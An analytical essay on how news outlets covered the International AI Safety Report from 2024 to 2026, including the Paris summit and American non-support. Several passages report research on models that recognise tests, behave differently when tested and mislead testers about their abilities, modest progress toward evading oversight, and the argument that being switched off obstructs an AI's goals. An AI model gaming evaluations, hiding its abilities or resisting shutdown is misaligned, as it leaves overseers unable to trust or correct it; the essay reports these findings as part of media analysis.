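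Still, the agency's account of each side differs a little from the report's. According to the executive summary, many economists expect new jobs and higher demand elsewhere to offset the losses, partly or perhaps completely. The agency changed "many economists" to "some researchers" and a possible full offset to a possible gain. On the pessimistic side, the summary says some researchers believe that automation may eventually lower average wages or employment once AI passes a certain level of capability. The writers called these claims controversial. The agency dropped the condition about capability and changed "may" to "will", so the two camps look more evenly matched, and more certain, than they do in the report.

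The four articles also omit the reason for the dispute. Some economists think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years, while others expect no sudden change. Their forecasts depend largely on how fast they expect AI to improve, how much work it could take over and how quickly firms would adopt it. An economist who doubts that AI agents will soon handle long tasks on their own has little reason to forecast mass unemployment. Two economists among the report's senior advisers, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the IMF, could have explained this to a reporter, but none of the articles quotes either of them.

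Jackson lists large-scale job losses, along with biological attacks, among the "nefarious use cases" that are growing in prevalence. The report classes job losses as a systemic risk, which can arise without a malicious user. She also lists bias and inaccuracy as nefarious uses, although the report classes both as malfunctions.

### From loss of control to extinction

Milmo's second Guardian piece, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, was a list of takeaways. Its entries include jobs, climate, cyberattacks, deepfakes, bioweapons and loss of control, and according to its subheading, opinion on extinction varies. The list conveyed the report's breadth better than the Associated Press story, which does not mention energy use or any other environmental harm.

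Extinction appears only briefly in the report itself, as one of several hypothesised outcomes of losing control over AI. Bengio's team cited the statement in which several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. But they added that a loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. Researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad terms.

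"Opinion varies" is therefore true, and it was a good choice for the subheading. But the experts in the report disagreed most sharply about an earlier step, whether AI will escape human control at all in the next several years. They were split on this much as they had been in the interim report.

The new edition reported that there was still broad agreement that existing AI lacks the capabilities to cause a loss of control. It added that systems had made modest progress towards some of the abilities they would probably need, such as using computers autonomously and identifying ways to evade oversight. Neither point appears in the articles by the Associated Press, Euronews, Jackson or Lowey, though the Canadian Press had included the agreement in May 2024. Jackson writes of AI agents' "innate ability to operate outside of the user's control", which readers could easily take to mean that loss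 of control is already happening.

The Associated Press did make one useful distinction, between people losing control because AI systems actively undermine oversight and losing it simply because they pay less attention. The report covers both possibilities and notes that researchers have studied the passive kind very little.

AFP's story from Paris gave loss of control the most prominence, putting it in the headline and attributing the warning to the report. In the article, however, the warning came from Bengio, who spoke of a possible loss of control in the longer term, with AI systems potentially motivated by "their own will to survive".

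The report argues, as the interim report did, that being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. The argument doesn't require an AI to have a will to survive. The report quotes a researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". It repeats the earlier caution about the mathematical models behind this idea and notes that nobody can directly observe the "goals" of a general-purpose AI system. AFP's headline gave little hint that the supposed warning was this tentative.

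### Uncertainty and choice in the trade press

Sebastian Klovig Skelton's *First international AI safety report published* appeared in Computer Weekly on 30 January. In the opening sentence, he wrote that the report would inform diplomatic discussions, but that there was still a "high degree of uncertainty" about the exact nature of many threats and how best to deal with them. In May 2024, Computer Weekly had led with disagreement among experts. "Uncertainty" probably suits the 2025 edition better, because the word also covers questions on which experts agree that they lack the evidence.

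The experts' disagreement over timing also leads to the edition's main message for governments, which Bengio's team called the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared. The dilemma gives politicians a problem to consider, without a recommendation.

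Jackson's first two paragraphs use o3 to explain why policymakers may have to decide before the evidence is in, much as Bengio did in his note. Despite its slips, her article therefore connects the news to the report's argument more closely than the Associated Press story, which doesn't mention this dilemma.

Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, written for readers who work in compliance, does not mention danger in its headline. The headline reflects the last of the report's key findings, that people's decisions will determine the future of AI. The article wrongly describes 96 experts as co-authors supervised by the advisory panel. The panel's members are among the 96, and they advised rather than supervised.

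Several articles relied heavily on the launch publicity. Greenberg's *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit*, for the technology site DIGIT, opened with a sentence from the UK government's press release, cutting little more than "published today". It also repeated the press release's claim that "more than 30 countries" had mandated the report. The report lists exactly 30 nominating countries.

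Lowey published his article on 12 February, the day after the Paris summit ended, but he still wrote that the report "will help inform discussions" there, rather than reporting whether it had. He used nearly the same words as Mila's launch statement two weeks before, both for this claim and for saying that the report would serve as a global handbook on AI safety.

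## The report at the Paris summit, February 2025

At the January launch, Mila and the British government promised that the report would inform discussions at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February with India as co-chair. Four major news stories about the summit's outcome don't mention the report. One is the Associated Press's *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). The AP had run a story on the report 13 days earlier. The others are the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*; the Guardian's main story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*; and the German broadcaster DW's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), which also draws on AFP and Reuters.

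The report did appear in the news in the days before the summit, mostly in stories about Bengio.

### Before the summit

On 5 February, Sky News published Clarke's (2025) interview with Bengio, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*. Bengio, who was in London to receive an engineering prize, warned that military and economic races lead to "cutting corners" on ethics and safety. Clarke mentions the report once, to introduce Bengio as its author and note that it would be presented in Paris. He doesn't say that the report also discusses competitive pressure, so the warning looks like Bengio's alone.

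Clarke included an opposing view, which most launch stories lacked. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the same prize, told him that no machine understands the physical world nearly as well as a house cat. Readers saw two famous researchers disagree, but couldn't tell how many others agreed with either of them.

AFP's story on Bengio's talk in Paris the next day also mixed his views with the report's. AFP attributed the calls for heavier regulation and more safety research to Bengio, but the caption on the Free Malaysia Today copy says that the report itself "pushed for tighter regulations", which its mandate forbids. AFP also compared the report to those of the UN climate panel and then immediately quoted Bengio's fear that humanity could disappear within ten years, which a reader could easily mistake for one of the report's findings.

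The report got its most prominent mention on the eve of the summit, in the first sentence of the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister now at Tsinghua University, thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and said she hadn't finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages. The article reported none of the report's findings. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* repeated her joke, giving the length as "more than 400 pages", and a summit review in the library of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, shortened the joke to "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read").

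This was a missed chance, because Fu and Bengio went on to argue about a subject the report covers. Fu held that open-source AI is safer because more people can find and fix its problems, and Bengio replied that criminals can misuse it. The report's section on models that anyone can download notes that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and discusses how much risk the release adds compared with a closed model. The BBC treated the exchange as a symbol of rivalry between countries, but two of the report's senior advisers were Fu's colleagues at Tsinghua.

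### What the summit stories covered

| Article | Published | Subject of the opening | Where the report appears | Purpose of the mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Sky News | 5 February | Arms race in AI | Second paragraph | Introduces Bengio |
| AFP, in The Standard | 7 February | Harmful effects of the race | Headline, second paragraph | Occasion for Bengio's warnings |
| BBC, on the panel | Eve of the summit | Fu Ying's joke | First sentence | Target of the joke |
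| Adamson and Madhani, Associated Press | 11 February | Vance on regulation | Absent | None |
| BBC, on the declaration | 11 February | Refusal to sign | Absent | None |
| The Guardian, in the Irish Examiner | 11 February | Refusal to sign | Absent | None |
| Hallam, DW | 11 February | The declaration and who signed it | Absent | None |

JD Vance gave his first major policy speech as US vice president on 11 February. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and criticised EU laws on social media and data privacy. He also told governments that technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes would let those regimes into their information infrastructure. He didn't name China, but its vice-premier was sitting a few yards away. According to the BBC, Vance wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety. None of the four stories quotes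 him on the report.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit declaration. The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought the reasons included alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government objected to.

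The press also had large investments to report. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that an EU initiative had reached €200 billion. The Associated Press and DW also covered a bid by Elon Musk and other investors to buy OpenAI, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, rejected while in Paris. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI executives, leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. OpenAI needs data centres, so its executives may have had more meetings with leaders who wanted to build them than most attendees did.

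The report was understandably missing from the opening paragraphs, since a vice president attacking his hosts' laws is bigger news than a two-week-old review. But a sentence about it would have helped further down in the stories. The BBC mentioned that Britain used to champion AI safety and had hosted the Bletchley Park summit, but not that Britain had commissioned a report there that had just been published. A reporter could have asked whether the national security questions Britain wanted in the declaration were the cyberattacks and biological weapons that the report covers.

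The Associated Press covered loss of control by quoting a NATO commander, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who said people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything". It did not report how likely researchers think loss of control is, although this is the most disputed risk in the report.

The summit's wider agenda doesn't explain the omission either. The Guardian's opening-day story, *‘Engine of inequality’* (Milmo, 2025), led with AI's effects on the environment and inequality, which the report also covers in its sections on energy use and on the gap between the few countries that develop AI and the rest.

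### What the declaration left out

The declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, does not mention the report. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, a reference would have fitted easily in the paragraph on "Trust and Safety", where the signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. The word "risks" occurs once in the text, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity".

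Two other passages make the omission look odder. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to set up a scientific panel on AI at the UN, but did not mention the international panel that had just advised on the report. They also recognised a need for more shared knowledge about AI and jobs, and proposed a network of observatories to supply it, although the report, published 13 days earlier, had a section on the labour market.

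The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 7 February, before Vance's speech, already leaves out the report. The final text is nearly identical, so the speech cannot have caused the omission.

American pressure behind the scenes is harder to rule out. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times story about American conditions for the statement, which reportedly included no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text refers to the environment and the UN, so the organisers either ignored most of these conditions or had given up on an American signature. Simply mentioning the report would not have broken any of them.

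Some coverage also gave the wrong impression of what the two countries had refused to sign. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) has a headline that better describes the Bletchley Park declaration than the Paris text, where safety is one item in a long list of aims and the subject of one short paragraph. A footnote in the Élysée's version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This limit may be part of why Britain disliked the statement's treatment of national security, though Britain had hosted or co-hosted those summits.

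Sources also differ on the number of signatories. The BBC reported 60 countries and the Associated Press more than 60. The Canadian list has 60 entries, but two are the EU and the African Union Commission, which leaves 58 countries.

### Why the report had so little presence

Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation is that the summit turned away from safety. He writes that the organisers moved discussion of the report to "a back room", that presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city, and that the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. He writes as a disappointed participant, and counts himself among the safety researchers who had misjudged the political mood. Other evidence supports some of his account. On the summit's second day, Bengio presented the report at a conference organised by a French think tank, Renaissance Numérique (2025), with Microsoft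 among its partners. He and his colleagues were not hard to find. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, among the attendees.

Kraus (2025) argues in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the retreat began before Donald Trump returned to office. France was already planning a summit about "action" by then, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI, partly to protect companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Kraus names the International AI Safety Report as one of the exceptions.

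An article on eTrade for all, a site about digital trade, called the summit's move from safety to innovation a success that the mainstream media had reported as a failure. The milder review in the ITU library described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". That contrast is unfair to the report, which proposes no rules and spends much of its space on technical tools.

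Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, suggested that the report itself was to blame for being left out of the summit's declaration. In his slides, *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, he praised the report's science and noted that it was meant to inform the Paris discussions, but added "that didn’t happen!" He thought it had missed the chance to give governments concrete advice, such as passing laws that make companies more transparent or funding enforcement agencies better.

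The ban on recommendations may explain why the report didn't shape the Paris declaration, since negotiators argue over proposals and a review without recommendations gives them nothing to accept or reject. But it doesn't explain why the declaration fails to mention the report. The interim report had no recommendations either, and official texts at Seoul still mentioned it. A summit can welcome a scientific report in one sentence without adopting anything from it.

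The press's silence is less surprising, because the trade press had ignored the mentions of the report at Seoul. A friendlier declaration in Paris would probably not have led to many more stories that mentioned the report.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton doctoral student who contributed to the report, was more sympathetic to part of what Vance said. His university interviewed him for Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, one of the few articles to discuss both the report and the speech. He thought the debate had moved over the previous couple of years from evidence to speculation about existential risk, and that Vance was partly resisting the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. He also thought openly disavowing safety was dangerous, because companies would then take more risks with their products.

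The summit stories only partly support this reading of Vance. The laws he criticised deal with social media and personal data, and nobody in those stories proposes shutting AI down. But Kraus reports that he did complain about "hand-wringing about safety". If Kapoor was right, the earlier coverage had hurt the report, because anyone who knew it only from Clarke's headline about superintelligence, or from Bengio's fear of human extinction in the AFP story, would have taken it for the kind of argument Vance was tired of hearing.

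Kapoor asks what AI adds to an existing danger. For example, a 2023 class at MIT showed that a language model could help malicious people make a bioweapon, but all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. He valued the report as an overview of this sort of evidence from contributors with "wildly different opinions", and thought governments should consider it as they pursued AI's benefits. He also found it helpful to see where the experts disagree, since those questions often need more research.

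## The second full report of February 2026: which findings became news

Several of the findings that the press reported on 3 February 2026 had been public since October, though few reporters seem to have noticed. The first of two Key Updates that Bengio's team published in the autumn had already covered AI's gold-medal results in mathematics, the extra safeguards against biological weapons, and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

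### The Key Updates of October and November 2025

In the foreword to the first update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, because significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. For example, he had to add a note on o3 to the January 2025 edition after the report was finished.

Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, gave a further reason in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), an opinion piece for the AI policy publication Transformer. They argued that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast AI is improving. Their example was reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These were new in January, when nobody was sure what they would lead to, and by October they were ordinary tools with millions of daily users.

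The October update is largely about what such models can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions from experts in over 100 subjects, the best models got about 26% right in August 2025, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. On a test made from real software problems, the best score rose from about 40% to over 60% in less than a year.

Bengio's team treated these scores with caution. Some models had apparently memorised test questions, and on a newer coding test designed to prevent this, the top model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. Jobs and wages had changed little overall. A few studies had found models that detected that they were being tested and then misled the testers about their abilities. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and the team was unsure what it meant for real use.

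In the November update, Bengio and colleagues reported that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards. The October opinion piece had named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that took such precautions because of how much information their models had about biological and other weapons.

PR Newswire carried a press release for each update, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Both contain nearly the same sentence about the field evolving too quickly for one annual report. Apart from these, the most substantial article about either update is the opinion piece, which the people responsible for the update wrote themselves. Of the February launch stories, only Transformer's mentions the October update, and none mentions the November one.

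Journalists probably struggle to interest editors in an update that isn't followed by a summit, especially one about risk management. Bengio intended the updates for the public as well as policymakers, but people who relied on the news still heard about the report only once a year.

### What each outlet picked

The launch press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) has six highlights: rising capabilities, fast but uneven adoption, deepfakes, safeguards against biological misuse, cyberattacks, and risk management that is improving but still fallible. The last includes the finding that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Jobs and AI companions (chatbots people use for friendship or emotional support) are not among the highlights.

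Milmo's (2026) Guardian article, *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’*, listed seven takeaways from the report. It was published at 05:00 GMT on launch day, five hours before the press release appeared on PR Newswire. The Irish Examiner ran the same article under a shorter headline, *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Politico led with AI companions, and a site called Tweetko reposted its story as *AI chatbots are not your friends, experts warn*.

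Three technology outlets covered the report more generally: BetaKit in Canada (*Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*), heise online in Germany, and Computer Weekly (*Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) is an interview. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) was written for security professionals. On 14 February, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily covered a Washington seminar on the report in Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026).

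In the table, "in a list" means that an article names the subject without reporting what the experts found.

| Text | Deepfakes | AI companions | Cyberattacks | Biological safeguards | Models that behave differently when tested | Jobs | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Milmo, the Guardian | Headline | Headline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
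| Politico, on Tweetko | In a list | Headline | In a list | Weapons only, in a list | No | No | No |
| BetaKit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with an error | No | No | No |
| heise online | In a list | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Computer Weekly | In a list | No | In a list | No | Consequence only | Yes | In one quote |
| Transformer | In a list | No | Yes | Weapons only | Yes | In a list | Yes |
| Security Management | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
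| Xu, China Daily | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The press release highlighted both deepfakes and cyberattacks, and every article except China Daily's at least mentions them. Deepfakes were also already in the news. BetaKit connected the finding to X's AI system, Grok, which was being criticized for producing sexual images of people without their consent.

Milmo's section on deepfakes includes a study in which 77% of participants mistook text written by ChatGPT for human writing, but the report's glossary limits deepfakes to sound and images. The executive summary is more cautious, describing the harms from AI-generated content as well documented but noting that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Computer Weekly was the outlet that reported this.

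On cyberattacks, Milmo explained that AI could help at various stages of an attack but could not yet carry out an entire attack alone. He also included Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding tool against 30 targets, with 80% to 90% of the work done without human intervention. Bengio used the same case in the Transformer interview to argue that AI's usefulness to hackers was growing much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such attacks. According to the report's executive summary, however, it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. None of the articles in the table mentions this uncertainty.

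### Companions

AI companions are the clearest case of a subject that became news even though the press release left it out. They take up only part of the report's section on human autonomy and are also missing from its list of key developments. Both Milmo and Politico quote Bengio on them, so the subject probably came up in interviews. He told the Guardian that their use had "spread like wildfire". Politico's readers in Brussels had a further reason to care, because two weeks earlier dozens of members of the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to look into restricting such services.

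The evidence that chatbots harm mental health is weak, and the better articles made that clear. Milmo reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% show signs of an acute mental health crisis, or about 490,000 people a week (out of 700 million). He added that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems, since people who already have such problems may use chatbots more. Politico reported that the evidence on psychological effects is mixed.

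The Irish Examiner had reprinted Milmo's article, which said that nobody had shown chatbots to cause mental health problems, but its own story opened much more confidently. *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* said that AI companions are "making some more lonely" and reducing their social contact. The report's executive summary says only that a small share of users "show patterns" of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, which could help explain the pattern.

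Politico carefully attributed opinions to Bengio, who expected new regulation, opposed special rules for companions, and urged governments and the Commission to build up their own AI expertise. Spotmedia's Romanian retelling, *AI chatbots are not our friends*, attributed this last request to "the authors", which turned a personal opinion into a recommendation that the report is not allowed to make. heise online made a similar change, although it was not retelling an interview. The executive summary lists stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and better-prepared institutions as examples of measures that build resilience, but heise's article says the report "calls for" them.

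### Weapons, tests and jobs

The report found that in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models as a precaution because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This finding is easy to get wrong because the companies had not established that the models would help, but Milmo explained it well. He added that some studies suggest AI gives substantially more help than an internet search, though researchers still need to confirm this.

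BetaKit also mentioned the safeguards but wrote that it is hard to tell how far they will constrain bad actors. In the executive summary, that doubt is about "material barriers", such as the difficulty of getting ingredients and equipment, which could still stop a person who has good instructions. BetaKit applied the doubt to the companies' software instead. heise online and Computer Weekly left out biological weapons, although they were one of the press release's six highlights.

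The finding that got the least attention concerned models that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. This also affects the safeguards, because companies decide how much protection a model needs partly by testing it before release. A reassuring result is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested and change its behaviour. Only Milmo and Transformer reported the finding properly. Milmo's example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become suspicious that it was being tested.

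Computer Weekly reported that "dangerous capabilities" could go undetected before deployment, but gave the wrong cause. It attributed the problem to systems that act autonomously, while the executive summary attributes it to models that distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. BetaKit covered a related problem, that test scores often don't predict how well a system works in practice, which can happen even when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

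Four of the outlets covered jobs in some detail, though the topic was not a highlight, and their accounts mostly agree. Studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on overall employment, while a British study had found slower hiring at companies highly exposed to AI, especially for junior roles. Security Management also printed the 60% figure for jobs exposed to AI in advanced economies, which the news agency and specialist articles examined from the 2025 launch had left out. The magazine kept the warning that the effect depends on how people develop and adopt AI, so the figure was not misleading.

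Computer Weekly covered the social side of the report in the most depth, writing at length about inequality and about people losing skills that they hand over to AI. Its examples include a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided, three months after AI support was introduced. It also listed the environment among the threats covered, although this edition had dropped that topic. It noted that bias gets much less space than in 2025 but did not mention that the writers had narrowed the scope on purpose.

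China Daily used none of the findings in the table. Xu wrote about harms that cross borders and about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xu quoted the warning that developers cannot recall such models after release, but omitted the preceding sentence about their research and commercial benefits. The article then reported that Chinese open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones, that China had produced 24.2% of notable models in 2024, and that its safety framework provides structured guidance on risk. Xu chose material for a national audience, as BetaKit did when it emphasized "Canadian AI godfather" Bengio, but went much further. Xu also opened by saying that the report and the seminar's participants had both highlighted the "urgent need" for stronger international coordination, and noted near the end that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

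### How certain was the report?

Three technology outlets published accounts that all had a basis in the report but could leave readers with very different ideas of what the experts knew. Computer Weekly opened by saying that the trajectory of general-purpose AI remains "deeply uncertain". heise said in its headline that existing safety practices are insufficient, which sounds like a settled verdict. BetaKit ended with a range of possible futures, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration.

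Computer Weekly and heise could both have taken their openings from the report's short conclusion. Bengio and colleagues write there that contributors differ on how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate, but they report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. One of these is that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". heise's headline included the insufficiency but left out the improvement. A few paragraphs later, the conclusion describes where AI is heading as "deeply uncertain".

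The experts largely agreed that today's safeguards fall short, but they disagreed about the future. TIME reported the agreement in a story mainly about the lack of American support for the report. Computer Weekly left it out, though it covered most of the conclusion's other points. Computer Weekly had also led with disagreement in May 2024 and with uncertainty in January 2025, so its journalists may by now see the report mainly in those terms.

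heise's opening is closer to what the experts agreed on, and others read the report in the same way. MLex's *AI risks grow as mitigation solutions struggle to keep up, scientists say* (2026), from a news service for people who follow regulation, had much the same message that morning and came with the executive summary. But heise was less careful further down. It wrote that the risk of loss of control "still exists", while according to the executive summary, current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving in relevant areas. Milmo and Computer Weekly both included that current AI isn't capable enough, a point that none of the news agency or specialist articles examined from the January 2025 launch had conveyed.

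BetaKit's range comes almost word for word from the executive summary, which says progress could slow or plateau for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. BetaKit also wrote that the authors "anticipate continued improvement". The summary says only that current trends are "consistent with" continued improvement, though the introduction says that most experts expect AI to keep improving.

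Readers learn little from a range like this without some idea of the odds, and the report includes a few estimates. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. None of the launch articles used these numbers, which are rough but show that informed people took dramatic acceleration seriously and mostly considered it unlikely.

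### Tasks of several hours by 2027

Milmo reported that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. If this continued, he wrote, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. According to the press release, AI had already completed some tasks of several hours in 2025. The two claims imply different success rates, which would explain the apparent contradiction, but neither text gives a rate.

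Milmo's forecast is based on an 80% success rate. In the section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio's team wrote that AI could complete well-specified software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and projected the trend from there. In the section on current capabilities, they put the limit at 25 minutes for 80% success and just over two hours for 50%. Milmo also left out that the length of a task is the time a human professional would need for it, so a reader might picture a program that runs for several hours.

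The measurements come from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI agents. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%. Anthropic released the model in November 2025, and Milmo mentions it in the same takeaway as the forecast. Going from 27 minutes to four hours takes about 3.15 doublings. At seven months each, that is 22 months from November 2025, or September 2027. The Guardian's forecast therefore fits 80% success, but at 50%, AI had already passed four hours when the article appeared.

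The seven-month doubling time was also a slow estimate, because it is an average over six years and AI had recently been improving faster. In the October Key Update, the task length for 50% success rises from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which means it doubled at least about every four and a half months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), later put the doubling time for METR's 80% figure at 4.2 months. At that pace, the wait for four-hour tasks would be 13 months instead of 22, ending around the end of 2026.

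METR's later figures for 50% success rose quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, five days before the launch, used a newer set of tasks and gave Opus 4.5 a limit of 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

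Bengio's team warned that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses, since a system that fails one task in five needs someone to check its work. The test tasks also leave out difficulties of real projects, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with colleagues, so the forecast doesn't mean that AI could do a programmer's job by the spring. Milmo quoted the report's judgment that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible", but he also wrote that his forecast is "the scenario under which AI becomes a real threat to jobs". An 80% success rate on tidy software problems doesn't support that claim. If he had mentioned that the systems succeed four times out of five, readers could have judged the claim for themselves.

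### Bengio's complaint about power

In the interview with Transformer, Bengio said that the media and the public pay too little attention to how AI could concentrate power. He meant companies that use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians who use it to strengthen their hold on power against opponents.

The articles in the table support what he said. Only the Transformer interview discusses a government using AI against its opponents, and it does so because he brought it up. Computer Weekly came closest among the others. It reported that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and near the end it quoted a line about "the concentration of wealth and influence".

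Reporters are only partly to blame for the lack of attention to concentration of power. The press release doesn't mention it, and none of the report's eight sections on risk is about it, though the 2025 edition had a section on market concentration. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, but it isn't in the table of contents. The press release also left out AI companions, but they reached headlines in the Guardian and Politico after Bengio talked about them. He could probably have done the same for concentration of power by raising it in more interviews, and a section in the report would have given reporters some evidence to cite.

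## The missing American support and the New Delhi summit, February 2026

On 3 February 2026, Harry Booth reported in TIME that the United States had declined to support the new edition. Neither the report nor its press release announced this. TIME's newsletter *In the Loop* summarised the story the same day under the heading "U.S. snubs international AI safety report". Bengio confirmed the lack of support to Booth and said the American government had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

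Booth could not establish why the United States had not supported the report. He noted that the country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and wrote that it was unclear whether the US government disliked the report's content or was retreating from international agreements in general. The Department of Commerce, which had provided the American panel member in 2025, did not reply to him.

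Under the project's 2024 terms, a panel member who objects to something can have the objection recorded in the report, as Ireland's nominee did that May. A government that leaves instead may object to the whole exercise. But Washington may also have worried that being listed would look like approval, whatever a footnote said. That would have been a reasonable worry, because the Associated Press had described the 2025 edition as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China".

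TIME's two pieces differ on how much the lack of American support mattered. Booth called it largely symbolic and wrote that the report doesn't depend on American backing. The newsletter presented it as calling the report's mission into question "at a critical moment".

Booth also overstated the American withdrawal, writing that the home of the leading AI developers had walked away from international efforts to understand and reduce the risks. Bengio and colleagues list 24 senior advisers, at least eight of whom work at American universities or research institutes, and the companies that reviewed drafts include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to a Brookings Institution analysis, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the American government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes an international network of such institutes.

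### Who followed TIME

Few others seem to have covered the story. The clearest follow-up is a newsletter post, Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), which relies on Booth's account but changes it in two places. It presents his paraphrase of Bengio, including the words "declined to sign the final version", as a direct quotation. It also attributes to Bengio Booth's own judgment that the move was largely symbolic. The post then supplies the missing motive, that the United States doesn't want any constraints. This may be true of the administration's general attitude, but it explains little here because the report doesn't impose any constraints.

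Transformer, which had interviewed Bengio before the launch, did not mention the missing American support in its article. Bengio told the site that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI, and compared this with managing nuclear risks. Readers would have better understood how hard such an agreement would be to reach if they had known that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had just declined to put its name to a summary of the evidence.

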